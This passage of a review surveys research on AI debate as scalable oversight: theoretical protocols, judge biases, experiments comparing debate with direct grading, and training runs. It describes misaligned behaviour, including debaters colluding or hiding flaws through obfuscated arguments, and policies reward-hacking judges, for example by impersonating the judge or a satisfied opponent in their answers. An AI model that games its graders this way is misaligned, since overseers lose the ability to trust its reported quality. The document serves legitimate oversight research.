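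Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, narrow the case for an opponent even with black-box judgments. They consider *robust* computations, where the result stays the same if a small fraction of the judgments are wrong. This lets the judge spot-check the prover. If the result can survive errors in 1% of the judgments, one of their protocols needs on the order of a hundred checks, however many judgments the full computation would use. They think robustness is a natural requirement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that depends on every answer being right isn't worth much.

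But not every computation is robust, and Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had already proved that no single-prover method can cover every computation. In a long contract, for example, one misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. A few spot-checks will probably miss it, but a critic who has read the whole contract can point to it. The work of Chen and colleagues doesn't support direct grading either, because their prover has to send checksums and formal proofs about its computation, which is far more than submitting an answer to be scored.

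### Debaters with limited computation

In the prime-counting debate, the critic has to count the primes itself to know which half of the range contains the false count, and real models don't have unlimited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed this problem with *doubly-efficient debate*, where the honest side needs only polynomial time, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited time. The proposer writes out its reasoning in full, the opponent disputes a step, and the judge rules on that step. Under their assumptions, the number of judgments stays constant however long the reasoning is, so a judge could settle a dispute over a contract by reading a fixed number of sentences.

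Having less to check matters most for human judges, though a model judge may also be more accurate on one sentence than on a whole contract. The main drawback is that the proposer has to write out every step in a form that a careful person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works.

*Recursive* debate avoids this by having the proposer split its claim into smaller claims and expand only the one in dispute, as in the prime-counting example. But a dishonest proposer can choose a split that hides where the error is. Suppose it claims that a very large number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no published method can find them efficiently on an ordinary computer. The proposer divides the range of possible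 factors into ten intervals and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which. It has to guess, and then guess again when the proposer splits the chosen interval. If only one claim in ten is false each time, the critic will guess right five times in a row in one debate out of 100,000.

Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. It is a serious objection to the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because here the lie is easy to tell and practically impossible to refute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) report that the problem also arose on its own in earlier experiments, so it doesn't depend on a contrived example from number theory.

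Their remedy, *prover-estimator debate*, no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. It works like this:

1. The prover gives an answer, and its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. It also says whether the estimator's probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply a different probability for the whole claim from the one it gave before, and the prover named the right direction, the prover earns a reward.
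4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats.
5. At the end the judge rules on a simple claim, and the last reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from that ruling.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. It can now win against an obfuscated argument by admitting uncertainty. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator can call each one 90% likely to be true while still giving the whole claim a low probability. The prover can't point to a bad estimate, because none is far off.

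An honest prover can lose under these rules. If a proof has 100 independent steps, all correct, an estimator that gives each step a 99% chance of being right is off by only one percentage point per step, but its estimates imply that the whole proof has only a 37% chance of being right. To rule out such cases, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require *stability*, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the main claim. A claim that most studies support a drug can meet this requirement. If two thirds of the studies support the drug, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority.

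An honest prover can win against any estimator if its argument is stable and it can answer the subclaims. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with comparable effort, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore errs towards rejecting good arguments rather than accepting bad ones. Its guarantees concern average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong about individual questions. The effort required also grows very quickly with the number of subclaims per round, which the theory assumes stays small. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

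Stability is defined differently from the robustness that Chen and colleagues require, but both exclude conclusions that depend on a single small judgment. Some of the problems where this kind of debate works best may therefore be problems where one prover and some spot-checks would be enough. The theory also fits the main training experiments poorly, because Kenton and colleagues trained on competition mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could leave mathematical subclaims to machine-checked proofs and use debate for less exact ones.

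### Whether training finds good play

All these guarantees apply to models that already play the game well. In *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI symposium paper, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator from small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long passages, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

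The training failed. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate after training, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that the game's incentives don't translate into something models can learn, and they argue that small scale isn't the only reason. Their evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. In the main run, the prover's behaviour hardly changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about where successful training would lead. The models struggled even to write relevant subclaims, the debates were shallow, and the commercial models' rulings were noisy. Guan and Hou also acknowledge that they didn't test for obfuscated arguments, the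 problem the protocol was meant to solve. The result suggests that a good theoretical equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice, but it doesn't refute the theory.

Even if training succeeds at first, it might later fail. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, the critic loses its ability to expose lies because it rarely encounters any, and lying becomes a winning strategy again. Training against a mix of current and earlier opponents may help, though they don't consider it a guaranteed fix. They also warn that the debaters need to be about equally strong, since a much stronger proposer could tell lies that its critic can't refute.

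The debaters might also collude. A critic that deliberately loses gives up reward, so training should discourage collusion, as long as the critic sometimes tries a real objection and is rewarded for it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for being honest, but this would let them earn reward by agreeing on the same lie. Kenton and colleagues accept that debate gives an accurate signal only if both models are trying their hardest to win. They plan to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to collude and to rely on training to keep them that way. Debate would then help preserve good behaviour, but couldn't be trusted to restore it in models already colluding against the judge.

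### Judges that are wrong in predictable ways

The theory also needs a judge that gets the final, simple questions right. Majority voting can reduce random mistakes. If a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its mistakes are independent, a majority of seven verdicts will be wrong only about 3% of the time. But if the judge always makes the same mistake on a certain kind of question, seven verdicts on those questions are no better than one. The eight votes that Kenton and colleagues take from one judge model have the same limitation.

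Geoffrey Irving, in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposed a partial defence. Suppose developers believe the judge is wrong on at most 1% of questions but don't know which ones. They could let the critic overwrite the judge's answers on up to 1% of questions, in whatever way hurts the proposer most. If both sides had unlimited computation, the proposer would then win only with an argument that holds up despite that many errors.

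It is hard to decide what the 1% should be a percentage of. A judge may do well on the questions people normally ask, but debaters choose which questions reach it, and training rewards them for choosing ones it gets wrong. If the judge fails on 1,000 out of a million ordinary questions, its error rate is 0.1%, but trained debaters could steer most of their disputes towards those 1,000. A commenter on the post raised the related problem that a critic could use its whole allowance on the few judgments that matter to the question at hand, and so defeat a correct answer. Developers can at least see which questions trained debaters ask, and could check the judge on a sample of them.

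Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) analysed 196 written explanations from debates in which one side used an argument designed to exploit a cognitive bias. In 62% of the explanations, the judge sided with that debater. This suggests that such arguments can be persuasive, but the figure is not an error rate. Judges who relied on physical evidence tended to be more accurate, though the numbers were small.

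In a 2026 theoretical paper on recursive debate, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors can let dishonest debaters win and that a varied jury might reduce this risk. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested some of these ideas in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), using language models prompted to hold true or false beliefs. When most of a panel shared a model and a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and larger panels did no better. Discussion among seven varied judges raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while in uniform panels it fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. The varied judges differed in their underlying models and assigned personas, so the cause of the improvement is unclear. The debaters were also untrained. Training against such a jury would give debaters a reason to look for mistakes that all its members share.

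## Whether a critic helps a fixed judge label answers correctly

Before training a model on a judge's verdicts, researchers can have the judge label the same answers with and without a critique to test whether the critic makes the verdicts more accurate. In such tests, critics have cut some judges' errors by almost half or more, but have made no measurable difference to other judges.

### Judges that could not read the text

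The first clear successes came from hidden-information experiments. Two studies, one by Michael and colleagues and one by Khan and colleagues, used difficult questions about science-fiction stories and let the judge see short quotations that software had matched to the text. In the first study, with people as both debaters and judges, the judges picked the right answer 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 did the debating. Khan and colleagues found a gain with model debaters. Their model judges were right 76% of the time after a debate, 54% after a consultancy and 48% with no help.

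In ordinary AI feedback, though, the grader would read the story. When Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the full text, it scored 92.5%. Their debates gave the judge part of the information that the experimenters had withheld. This is useful if a judge can't see the evidence, but a judge that read the story without a debate did better than one that saw only the debate. Khan and colleagues also warn that the method relied on the checked quotations, because without them a debater could make up a story in which the wrong answer was right.

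*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (DeepMind, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, in six of which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate beat consultancy on all nine. Each judge also chose between the two possible answers without reading any arguments, which is close to direct grading. On the text-only tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 judged better with debate than without it, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters, did worse with debate.

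### Why beating consultancy is not enough

Consultancy can make a judge less accurate than it would be alone, so debate can beat consultancy and still do worse than direct grading. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time by itself, and a persuasive consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time lowers that to 60%. If debate brings the judge to 70%, it is ten points better than consultancy but five points worse than the judge alone. If the judge always accepted the consultant's answer, its accuracy would fall to 50%. The DeepMind team acknowledged in 2024 that consultancy was probably a weak baseline because it can mislead the judge in this way.

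Letting the consultant choose its own answer makes the comparison fairer, but the consultant can still mislead the judge. In the DeepMind experiments, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of the text-only questions where nothing was hidden from the judge. When it chose a wrong answer, the judge found it just as convincing as when it chose a right one. Adding an opponent made the judge much better at catching the wrong choices, but the judge also rejected some correct ones.

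### A test with nothing hidden

Few experiments have compared debate with direct grading when the judge can see the whole problem. The most detailed one, reported in a May 2026 preprint by Elasky and colleagues, used five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. Three pairs worked on 976 programming-contest problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct. In these pairs, Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B (the larger Qwen pair), Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B (the smaller Qwen pair), and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. The other two, a Gemini pair and an Opus pair, worked on ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 logic puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. An answer is correct only if every cell matches.

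The gap in ability between debater and judge was much wider on the puzzles than on the programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles by itself, and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On the programming problems, the larger Qwen debater solved 74% and its judge solved 65%.

For each problem, the proposer wrote an answer. The critic worked through it and declared whether it agreed. The two then exchanged two rounds of speeches, and the judge labelled the answer correct or incorrect. The researchers also ran shorter versions. In one, the judge read only the answer and the critic's opening statement. In another, which they call "opening-only consultancy", the judge read only the problem and the answer. Despite the name, this version is direct grading, because nobody argues for a position.

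They score the judge with *macro-F1*, which prevents it from doing well by approving everything. F1 measures how well the judge applies one label:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "correct", a hit is a correct answer that the judge approves, a false alarm is a wrong answer that it approves, and a miss is a correct answer that it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect".

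Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that approves all 100 is right 70% of the time. Its F1 is 0.82 for "correct" but 0 for "incorrect", since it never uses that label, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.41. A judge that approves 63 of the correct answers and rejects 18 of the 30 wrong ones is right 81% of the time, and its macro-F1 is 0.76.

### Debate against direct grading

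In June 2026 Elasky and colleagues published an update that added competition mathematics for the three pairs that had worked on programming. That makes eight combinations of models and task. The macro-F1 scores were:

| Task | Debater and judge | Consultancy | Direct grading | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.766 | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
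| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.615 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | larger Qwen pair | 0.692 | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss pair | 0.777 | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | smaller Qwen pair | 0.741 | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | larger Qwen pair | 0.535 | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss pair | 0.682 | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | smaller Qwen pair | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

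Full debate beat direct grading by 0.15 to 0.19 for both logic pairs and for the larger Qwen pair on code. The larger Qwen pair also gained about 0.05 on mathematics. The difference was 0.01 or less in three of the other four rows, and in the fourth, the smaller Qwen pair on mathematics, debate was worse by 0.05.

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight, because they compare debate mainly with consultancy. The extra success is gpt-oss on mathematics, where debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682. Direct grading scored 0.750, so a developer already using AI feedback would have gained nothing from debate.

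The size of the logic gains is uncertain because there were only 120 puzzles. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of one critique over direct grading was 0.07 to 0.28 for the Gemini pair and 0.04 to 0.24 for the Opus pair. The larger Qwen pair's interval on code was narrower, from 0.15 to 0.23. The intervals for gpt-oss (−0.04 to 0.01) and the smaller Qwen pair (−0.01 to 0.06) both included zero, though a critic might have helped the smaller Qwen judge a little.

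The mathematics rows deserve less weight. In the preprint, Elasky and colleagues had excluded mathematics problems that can be marked with an answer key, calling them a poor test of debate. In one pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number without justifying a key step, and the critic accepted the step without checking it. The critic would count as right under the answer key, even though it missed the kind of gap a critic is supposed to find. The June update used such problems anyway, after the researchers had corrected many of the answers in one of the three problem sets.

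### Which mistakes the critic corrected

A judge can approve a wrong answer or reject a correct one, and the preprint reports these errors separately. The figures below are percentages of all answers. The last column shows how often the critic itself agreed with a wrong answer or disagreed with a correct one.

| Pair and task | Wrong answers approved: direct grading → debate | Correct answers rejected: direct grading → debate | All judge errors: direct grading → debate | Critic's errors |
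|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, logic | 13.3 → 8.3 | 10.8 → 0.0 | 24.2 → 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Opus, logic | 16.0 → 18.5 | 21.0 → 0.8 | 37.0 → 19.3 | 21.9 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 17.0 → 8.7 | 4.7 → 3.4 | 21.7 → 12.1 | 10.7 |
| gpt-oss, code | 13.0 → 13.5 | 3.7 → 3.4 | 16.7 → 16.9 | 20.3 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 11.3 → 14.9 | 13.8 → 7.5 | 25.1 → 22.4 | 23.7 |

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate makes judges approve fewer wrong answers. They report falls of 7 to 10 percentage points for the three pairs that benefited, but they are comparing debate with consultancy, in which the proposer's defence had made some judges too trusting. The larger Qwen judge also approved far fewer wrong programs with debate than with direct grading. About 26% of the programs were wrong, which implies that it approved roughly two thirds of the wrong ones when grading directly and one third with debate. The Opus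 judge approved slightly more wrong answers with debate than alone.

The Opus judge improved because it rejected fewer correct answers. Opus 4.5 could solve only 29% of the puzzles, and when it judged an answer alone, it sometimes worked out a mistaken rule and rejected a correct grid for not fitting it. The critic, which was free to agree with the proposer, could explain why the grid was right. An explanation from the proposer also reduced these rejections. Under consultancy, the Opus judge rejected correct answers in only 2.5% of cases, but it approved wrong ones in 27.7%. The critic was more useful than the proposer's defence because it reduced wrongful rejections without increasing wrongful approvals as much.

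During training, a critic therefore makes the judge stricter, but it may also raise the scores of correct answers that the judge would have failed to recognise, so the policy can learn from those too.

### Why some judges benefited

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is a better grader than the judge and the judge checks what it says. In the preprint, both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two.

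The critic's advantage over the judge at checking answers matters more than a popular alternative explanation, the gap between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. Every debater in the preprint checked answers better than it produced them. The debaters solved 60% to 74% of the problems, but as critics they correctly judged 76% to 91% of the answers. This gap existed even for the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen debaters, whose critiques brought no benefit because their judges were already about as good at checking answers.

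To find out whether judges checked the critiques, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and fill in a questionnaire about each verdict, noting signs of independent work such as tracing a program's steps or constructing a new test. The judges in the three successful pairs did such work in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts in every format. The gpt-oss judge did it in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw only the answer, but in 16% when it also saw one critique and 31% after a full debate. For the smaller Qwen judge, the figures were 61%, 25% and 53%. Seeing a critique seems to have made these two judges less likely to check for themselves.

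In one programming problem, a critic's objection led the larger Qwen judge to find an error it had missed alone. The program had to build a tree, a branching structure of connected points, in which the sizes of all the branches added up to a given total. Working alone, the judge traced the sample inputs, found that they worked and approved the program. The critic then pointed out that the program accepted totals too small for any tree to have. The judge worked out the true minimum, tried a case with three points that neither debater had suggested, and found that the program's tree had the wrong total.

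In a debate between the gpt-oss models, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The evidence for the checking condition is weaker than the evidence for the critic's advantage. No person checked a sample of Claude's questionnaires. And because the same two pairs failed both conditions, the experiment can't show whether failing just one would stop debate from working. Five pairs is also a small number from which to infer a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge.

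Their June update makes the checking condition look even weaker. On code, Elasky and colleagues measured each judge's *recall*, the share of relevant cases it identified. The larger Qwen judge's recall fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This was the largest drop among the three judges, even though Claude had rated this judge as checking nearly every time. The researchers concluded that judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critics. Part of the drop is probably due to difficulty, because critics tend to be wrong on hard problems that the judge would also find hard alone. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of rubber stamping, researchers could show a judge the same answers with sound and faulty critiques.

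The error rates also suggest that judges mostly adopt a good critic's opinion. For the three successful pairs, the judge's error rate after a debate was within three percentage points of the critic's. A developer could have had about the same accuracy by leaving out the judge and asking the critic, a stronger model, to grade the answers directly, as the sceptic recommends. The gpt-oss judge is a partial exception. Its critic made more mistakes than it did, yet its error rate hardly changed, so it can't have simply adopted the critic's opinions.

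A defender of debate can reply that the judge is meant to guard against an untrusted critic. These critics were not rewarded for misleading the judge or penalized for agreeing with a correct answer. If training encouraged them to mislead it, a judge that repeats the critic's opinion would no longer be safe. A judge that checks the critic's claims would then be worth having, even if it adds little accuracy when the critic is honest.

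### How much a better judge would gain alone

The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code depended heavily on how Elasky and colleagues set up direct grading. In two further experiments, they kept the programs and critiques the same and changed only the judge's instructions or the judge itself.

The original instructions told the judge to verify the program independently, treat the proposer's defence as biased and find a specific failing input before rejecting anything. The team became suspicious of these instructions after reading cases where the judge had overruled both debaters. In one, the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, and it passed all ten tests. The judge rejected it, claiming that it corrupted a list, although the line above the supposed bug prevented this.

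The researchers removed the sceptical instructions, expecting the debates to improve. Instead, the judge got better at grading alone and debate scores barely moved. Using the 122B model as the judge had a similar effect:

| Judge and instructions | Direct grading | Answer and one critique | Gain from the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.185 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.847 | 0.101 |
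| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.057 |

Changing only the instructions removed almost half of the critique's apparent benefit. The remaining gain of about 0.10 is a better estimate of how much the critic helped this judge. The score with a critique stayed at about 0.85 in all four rows, probably because the critic's accuracy limited it.

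With simpler instructions, the gpt-oss judge's score for direct grading fell from 0.792 to 0.723. Part of the fall may come from formatting, because this judge also produced more verdicts that the software couldn't read. Debate still gave it no significant benefit. The researchers didn't repeat the logic experiments with simpler instructions, so the gains in those experiments might shrink too.

The rows with the 122B judge are the most encouraging for debate as an addition to ordinary AI feedback. The critic was the same model as the judge, and so no more capable, yet its critique still raised the score by about 0.05, probably because the critic did extra work on the answer. A lone judge with more time to think might have found the same flaws, but the researchers didn't test one with as much computation as the critic and judge used together.

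They did run a different control for computation. On the programming problems, they gave the judge two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. Adding the second consultant raised macro-F1 from 0.695 to 0.717 for the larger Qwen pair, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and lowered it from 0.694 to 0.638 for the smaller pair. This preliminary test shows that a second consultant is no substitute for a critic, but not that debate beats direct grading with the same computation.

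### What the rebuttals added

The speeches after the critic's opening statement made little difference. For the three successful pairs in the preprint, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them on 94% to 99% of problems. The smaller Qwen judge's verdicts changed more often, with 104 of 988 moving from rejection to approval and 28 the other way, but its overall error rate stayed almost the same. In 2024 the DeepMind team had also found no significant difference between one round of speeches and three.

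Dropping the later speeches saves most of the extra cost. These are the preprint's estimates for one problem, leaving out the cost of writing the answer:

| Pair and task | Direct grading | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen, code | $0.016 | $0.021 | $0.059 |
| Gemini, logic | $0.06 | $0.13 | $0.49 |
| Opus, logic | $0.43 | $0.76 | $1.55 |

Labelling the 512,000 answers in the imagined training run would cost about $8,000 with direct grading, $11,000 with one critique and $30,000 with full debate at the larger Qwen pair's prices, and about $220,000, $389,000 and $794,000 at the Opus pair's. These amounts assume one verdict per answer. For the pairs that benefit, one critique is cheap for how much it improves the labels, but the later speeches multiply the cost and barely change the labels, though they might still affect what debaters learn in training.

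### Whether the score favours debate

The commenter who had called Elasky and colleagues' protocol a scaffolded grader also objected that macro-F1 could make debate look better than it was. Consultancy encourages judges to approve answers, and F1 tends to be lower for a judge that uses one label much more than the other. Suppose one judge approves half of all answers at random and another approves 90% at random. Neither can tell right answers from wrong ones, but the first could have a much higher F1. The commenter asked for plain accuracy figures.

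Elasky and colleagues agreed that the preprint had this gap and ran two checks. They first calculated what random judges would score if they approved answers as often as the real judges did. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the debate judge approved 79% of answers and the consultancy judge 86%. Random judges with those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 0.01. The real difference was 0.14, so the consultancy judge's higher approval rate explains very little of it.

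They then used *Youden's J*, a measure from medical testing:

J = share of correct answers approved + share of wrong answers rejected − 1

A judge that guesses at random scores 0 on average, however often it approves, and a perfect judge scores 1. On this measure, debate significantly beat consultancy in all five cases the researchers counted as successes. Plain accuracy also rose, by about 11 percentage points for each logic pair, 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair on code, and 2.5 and 5.0 for the larger Qwen and gpt-oss pairs on mathematics.

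Those replies answer the objection for the comparison with consultancy, and the error rates in the preprint allow the same check against direct grading. With debate, accuracy rose by about 16 points for the Gemini pair, 18 for the Opus pair and 10 for the larger Qwen pair on code. J for that Qwen pair rose from roughly 0.29 under direct grading to 0.62 with debate. The choice of score therefore doesn't explain the main gains, although the sceptical instructions explain part of the gain for the larger Qwen pair.

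### Results from other experiments

The same researchers, Elasky and Nakasako, had reported mostly negative results a few months earlier, in February 2026. They found that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, and that judges did as well or better when they saw only the debaters' answers. Each debater could propose its own answer, and when both answers were wrong, the judge tended to accept whichever argument sounded plausible.

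Elasky and colleagues attribute the poor results on one set of programming tasks to bad labels. With debate, the judge approved 90% of the programs marked wrong, compared with 30% under direct grading. An audit then found flaws in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. One task asked for a list of dates including both the first and the last day, but its test required a list one day shorter. Both debaters wrote programs that followed the instructions. The judge approved them, but the test marked them wrong.

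Bad labels plausibly explain that result, but the researchers also changed the rules of the debate and replaced several sets of problems before they got positive results. They had good reasons for these changes, but trying several designs makes it more likely that one will look good partly by luck, so tests by other groups are especially important.

Carro and colleagues published such a test in October 2026. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 pairs of statements about science and technology, with one copy assigned the true statement and the other the false one. Each judge model chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards. These are the results for judges that the researchers had not prompted to hold particular beliefs:

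| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma's decline were statistically significant. Gemma's decline, which left it slightly below chance, fits the DeepMind team's 2024 finding that the weakest judge did worse with debate. In both experiments the debaters had to take opposite sides, so the judge always heard a case for the wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues' critics could agree with a correct answer, which may have prevented a similar decline in their weaker judges.

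The subject of the debates may also have mattered. A judge can test a claim about a program by working through an example, but a model without sources can only check a claim about the history of supersonic aircraft against what it learned in training. If its training didn't cover the claim, it has to choose between two confident accounts. Judges in the hidden-information experiments had quotations that software had checked. For factual questions, a critic that must supply sources the judge can open might therefore help more than one that can only argue.

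## Whether debate holds up when a model is trained against the judge

The judges in those experiments graded answers from models that had never trained against them. During training, a policy has many chances to find the kinds of wrong answer that its judge accepts. The most direct test of debate is therefore to train one policy with a critic and another without, and compare how the judge's verdicts change.

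### How a lone judge fails

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small language models on school mathematics, using frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but no critique. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller model's test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A 1-billion-parameter judge ended up accepting almost every answer, though only 2% were correct by then. The wrong solutions that were accepted tended to look like ordinary work. In one, the model correctly worked out three numbers, 5, 8 and 28, but added them to get 31 instead of 41.

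Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar pattern when a model judged its own answers. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy near 20%. During training, the judge's approval rate rose from 72% to 94%, and accuracy stayed where it was. Zhou also derives a limit on how far the two can drift apart:

approval rate − true accuracy ≤ 1 − true accuracy

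A judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so it can overrate a policy that is right 20% of the time by up to 80 percentage points, but one that is right 75% of the time by at most 25. Reward hacking can therefore do the most damage on tasks that the policy usually gets wrong.

Testing the judge alone before training gives little warning of which flaws a policy will learn to exploit. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) compared several ways to predict which kinds of wrong answer these would be. The judge's ordinary accuracy predicted worse than chance. A measure called exposure, which takes account of both the judge's tendency to accept a kind of wrong answer and the policy's tendency to produce it, did far better. One control experiment used a judge rigged to accept any answer without the usual box around it. A policy that hadn't been primed to leave out the box did so only 5 times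 in 76,800 answers, and never learned to exploit the flaw. A small flaw that the policy hits often can do more harm in a training run than a glaring one it doesn't find.

### The first attempts to train debaters

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not make judges significantly more accurate. The first success came a year later in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, where Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about short stories that the judge couldn't read. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo tuned on human verdicts, picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often after the training. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not clearly improve the judge's accuracy. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, whereas the consultant quoted less and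 repeated itself more.

This improved the judge's verdicts, but it couldn't improve the answers, because the experimenters assigned each debater a side. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said researchers had shown that debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but their goal was to train more accurate models. He expected this to take the kind of investment that companies already put into human feedback.

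### DeepMind's comparison

Kenton and colleagues published the most informative test so far in August 2026. They trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. They used half of the problems for training and the other half to measure progress. The frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

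The team compared direct grading with debate in which the critic speaks once. Both used the average of eight judge votes as the reward, and in debate a single model learned both roles. In these runs, the team used the true answers only to track the policy's accuracy and the quality of the judge's verdicts.

For the judge, they used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

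MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) during training. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge that guesses has an MCC of about 0. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 63 of those and 9 of the wrong ones, for an MCC of 0.61. If the policy then learns to write more persuasively without getting more answers right, the judge might approve 69 of the correct answers and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward would rise from 0.72 to 0.96, while the MCC would fall to 0.20.

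Under direct grading, the MCC fell steadily. The policy's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked early and then declined. With debate, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. These were the peaks on the problems kept out of training:

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grading | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
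| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True answers (RLVR) | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Debate closed a little under half of the distance between direct grading and training on the true answers:

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% comes from a difference of only 2.1 points, so it is sensitive to small errors. If debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval and the other two figures were exact, debate would have closed only 23% of the gap. The ceiling also comes from a single run. The team puts the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

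### Why the plateau matters more than the peak

Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak. They could find the best point in each run only because they had the true answers. A developer training a model to write research reports doesn't have these, and sees only that the judge's scores are still rising. The natural response is to keep training, which makes the model worse under direct grading but does little harm under debate. Comparing peaks therefore overstates how well direct grading would do in practice, because it assumes that training stops at the best point.

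The answers also looked different under direct grading, where the policy learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare some problems flawed, and to include text written as if by the judge or by an opponent who had found nothing wrong. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's verdicts became less careful, shrinking from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeating the policy's steps.

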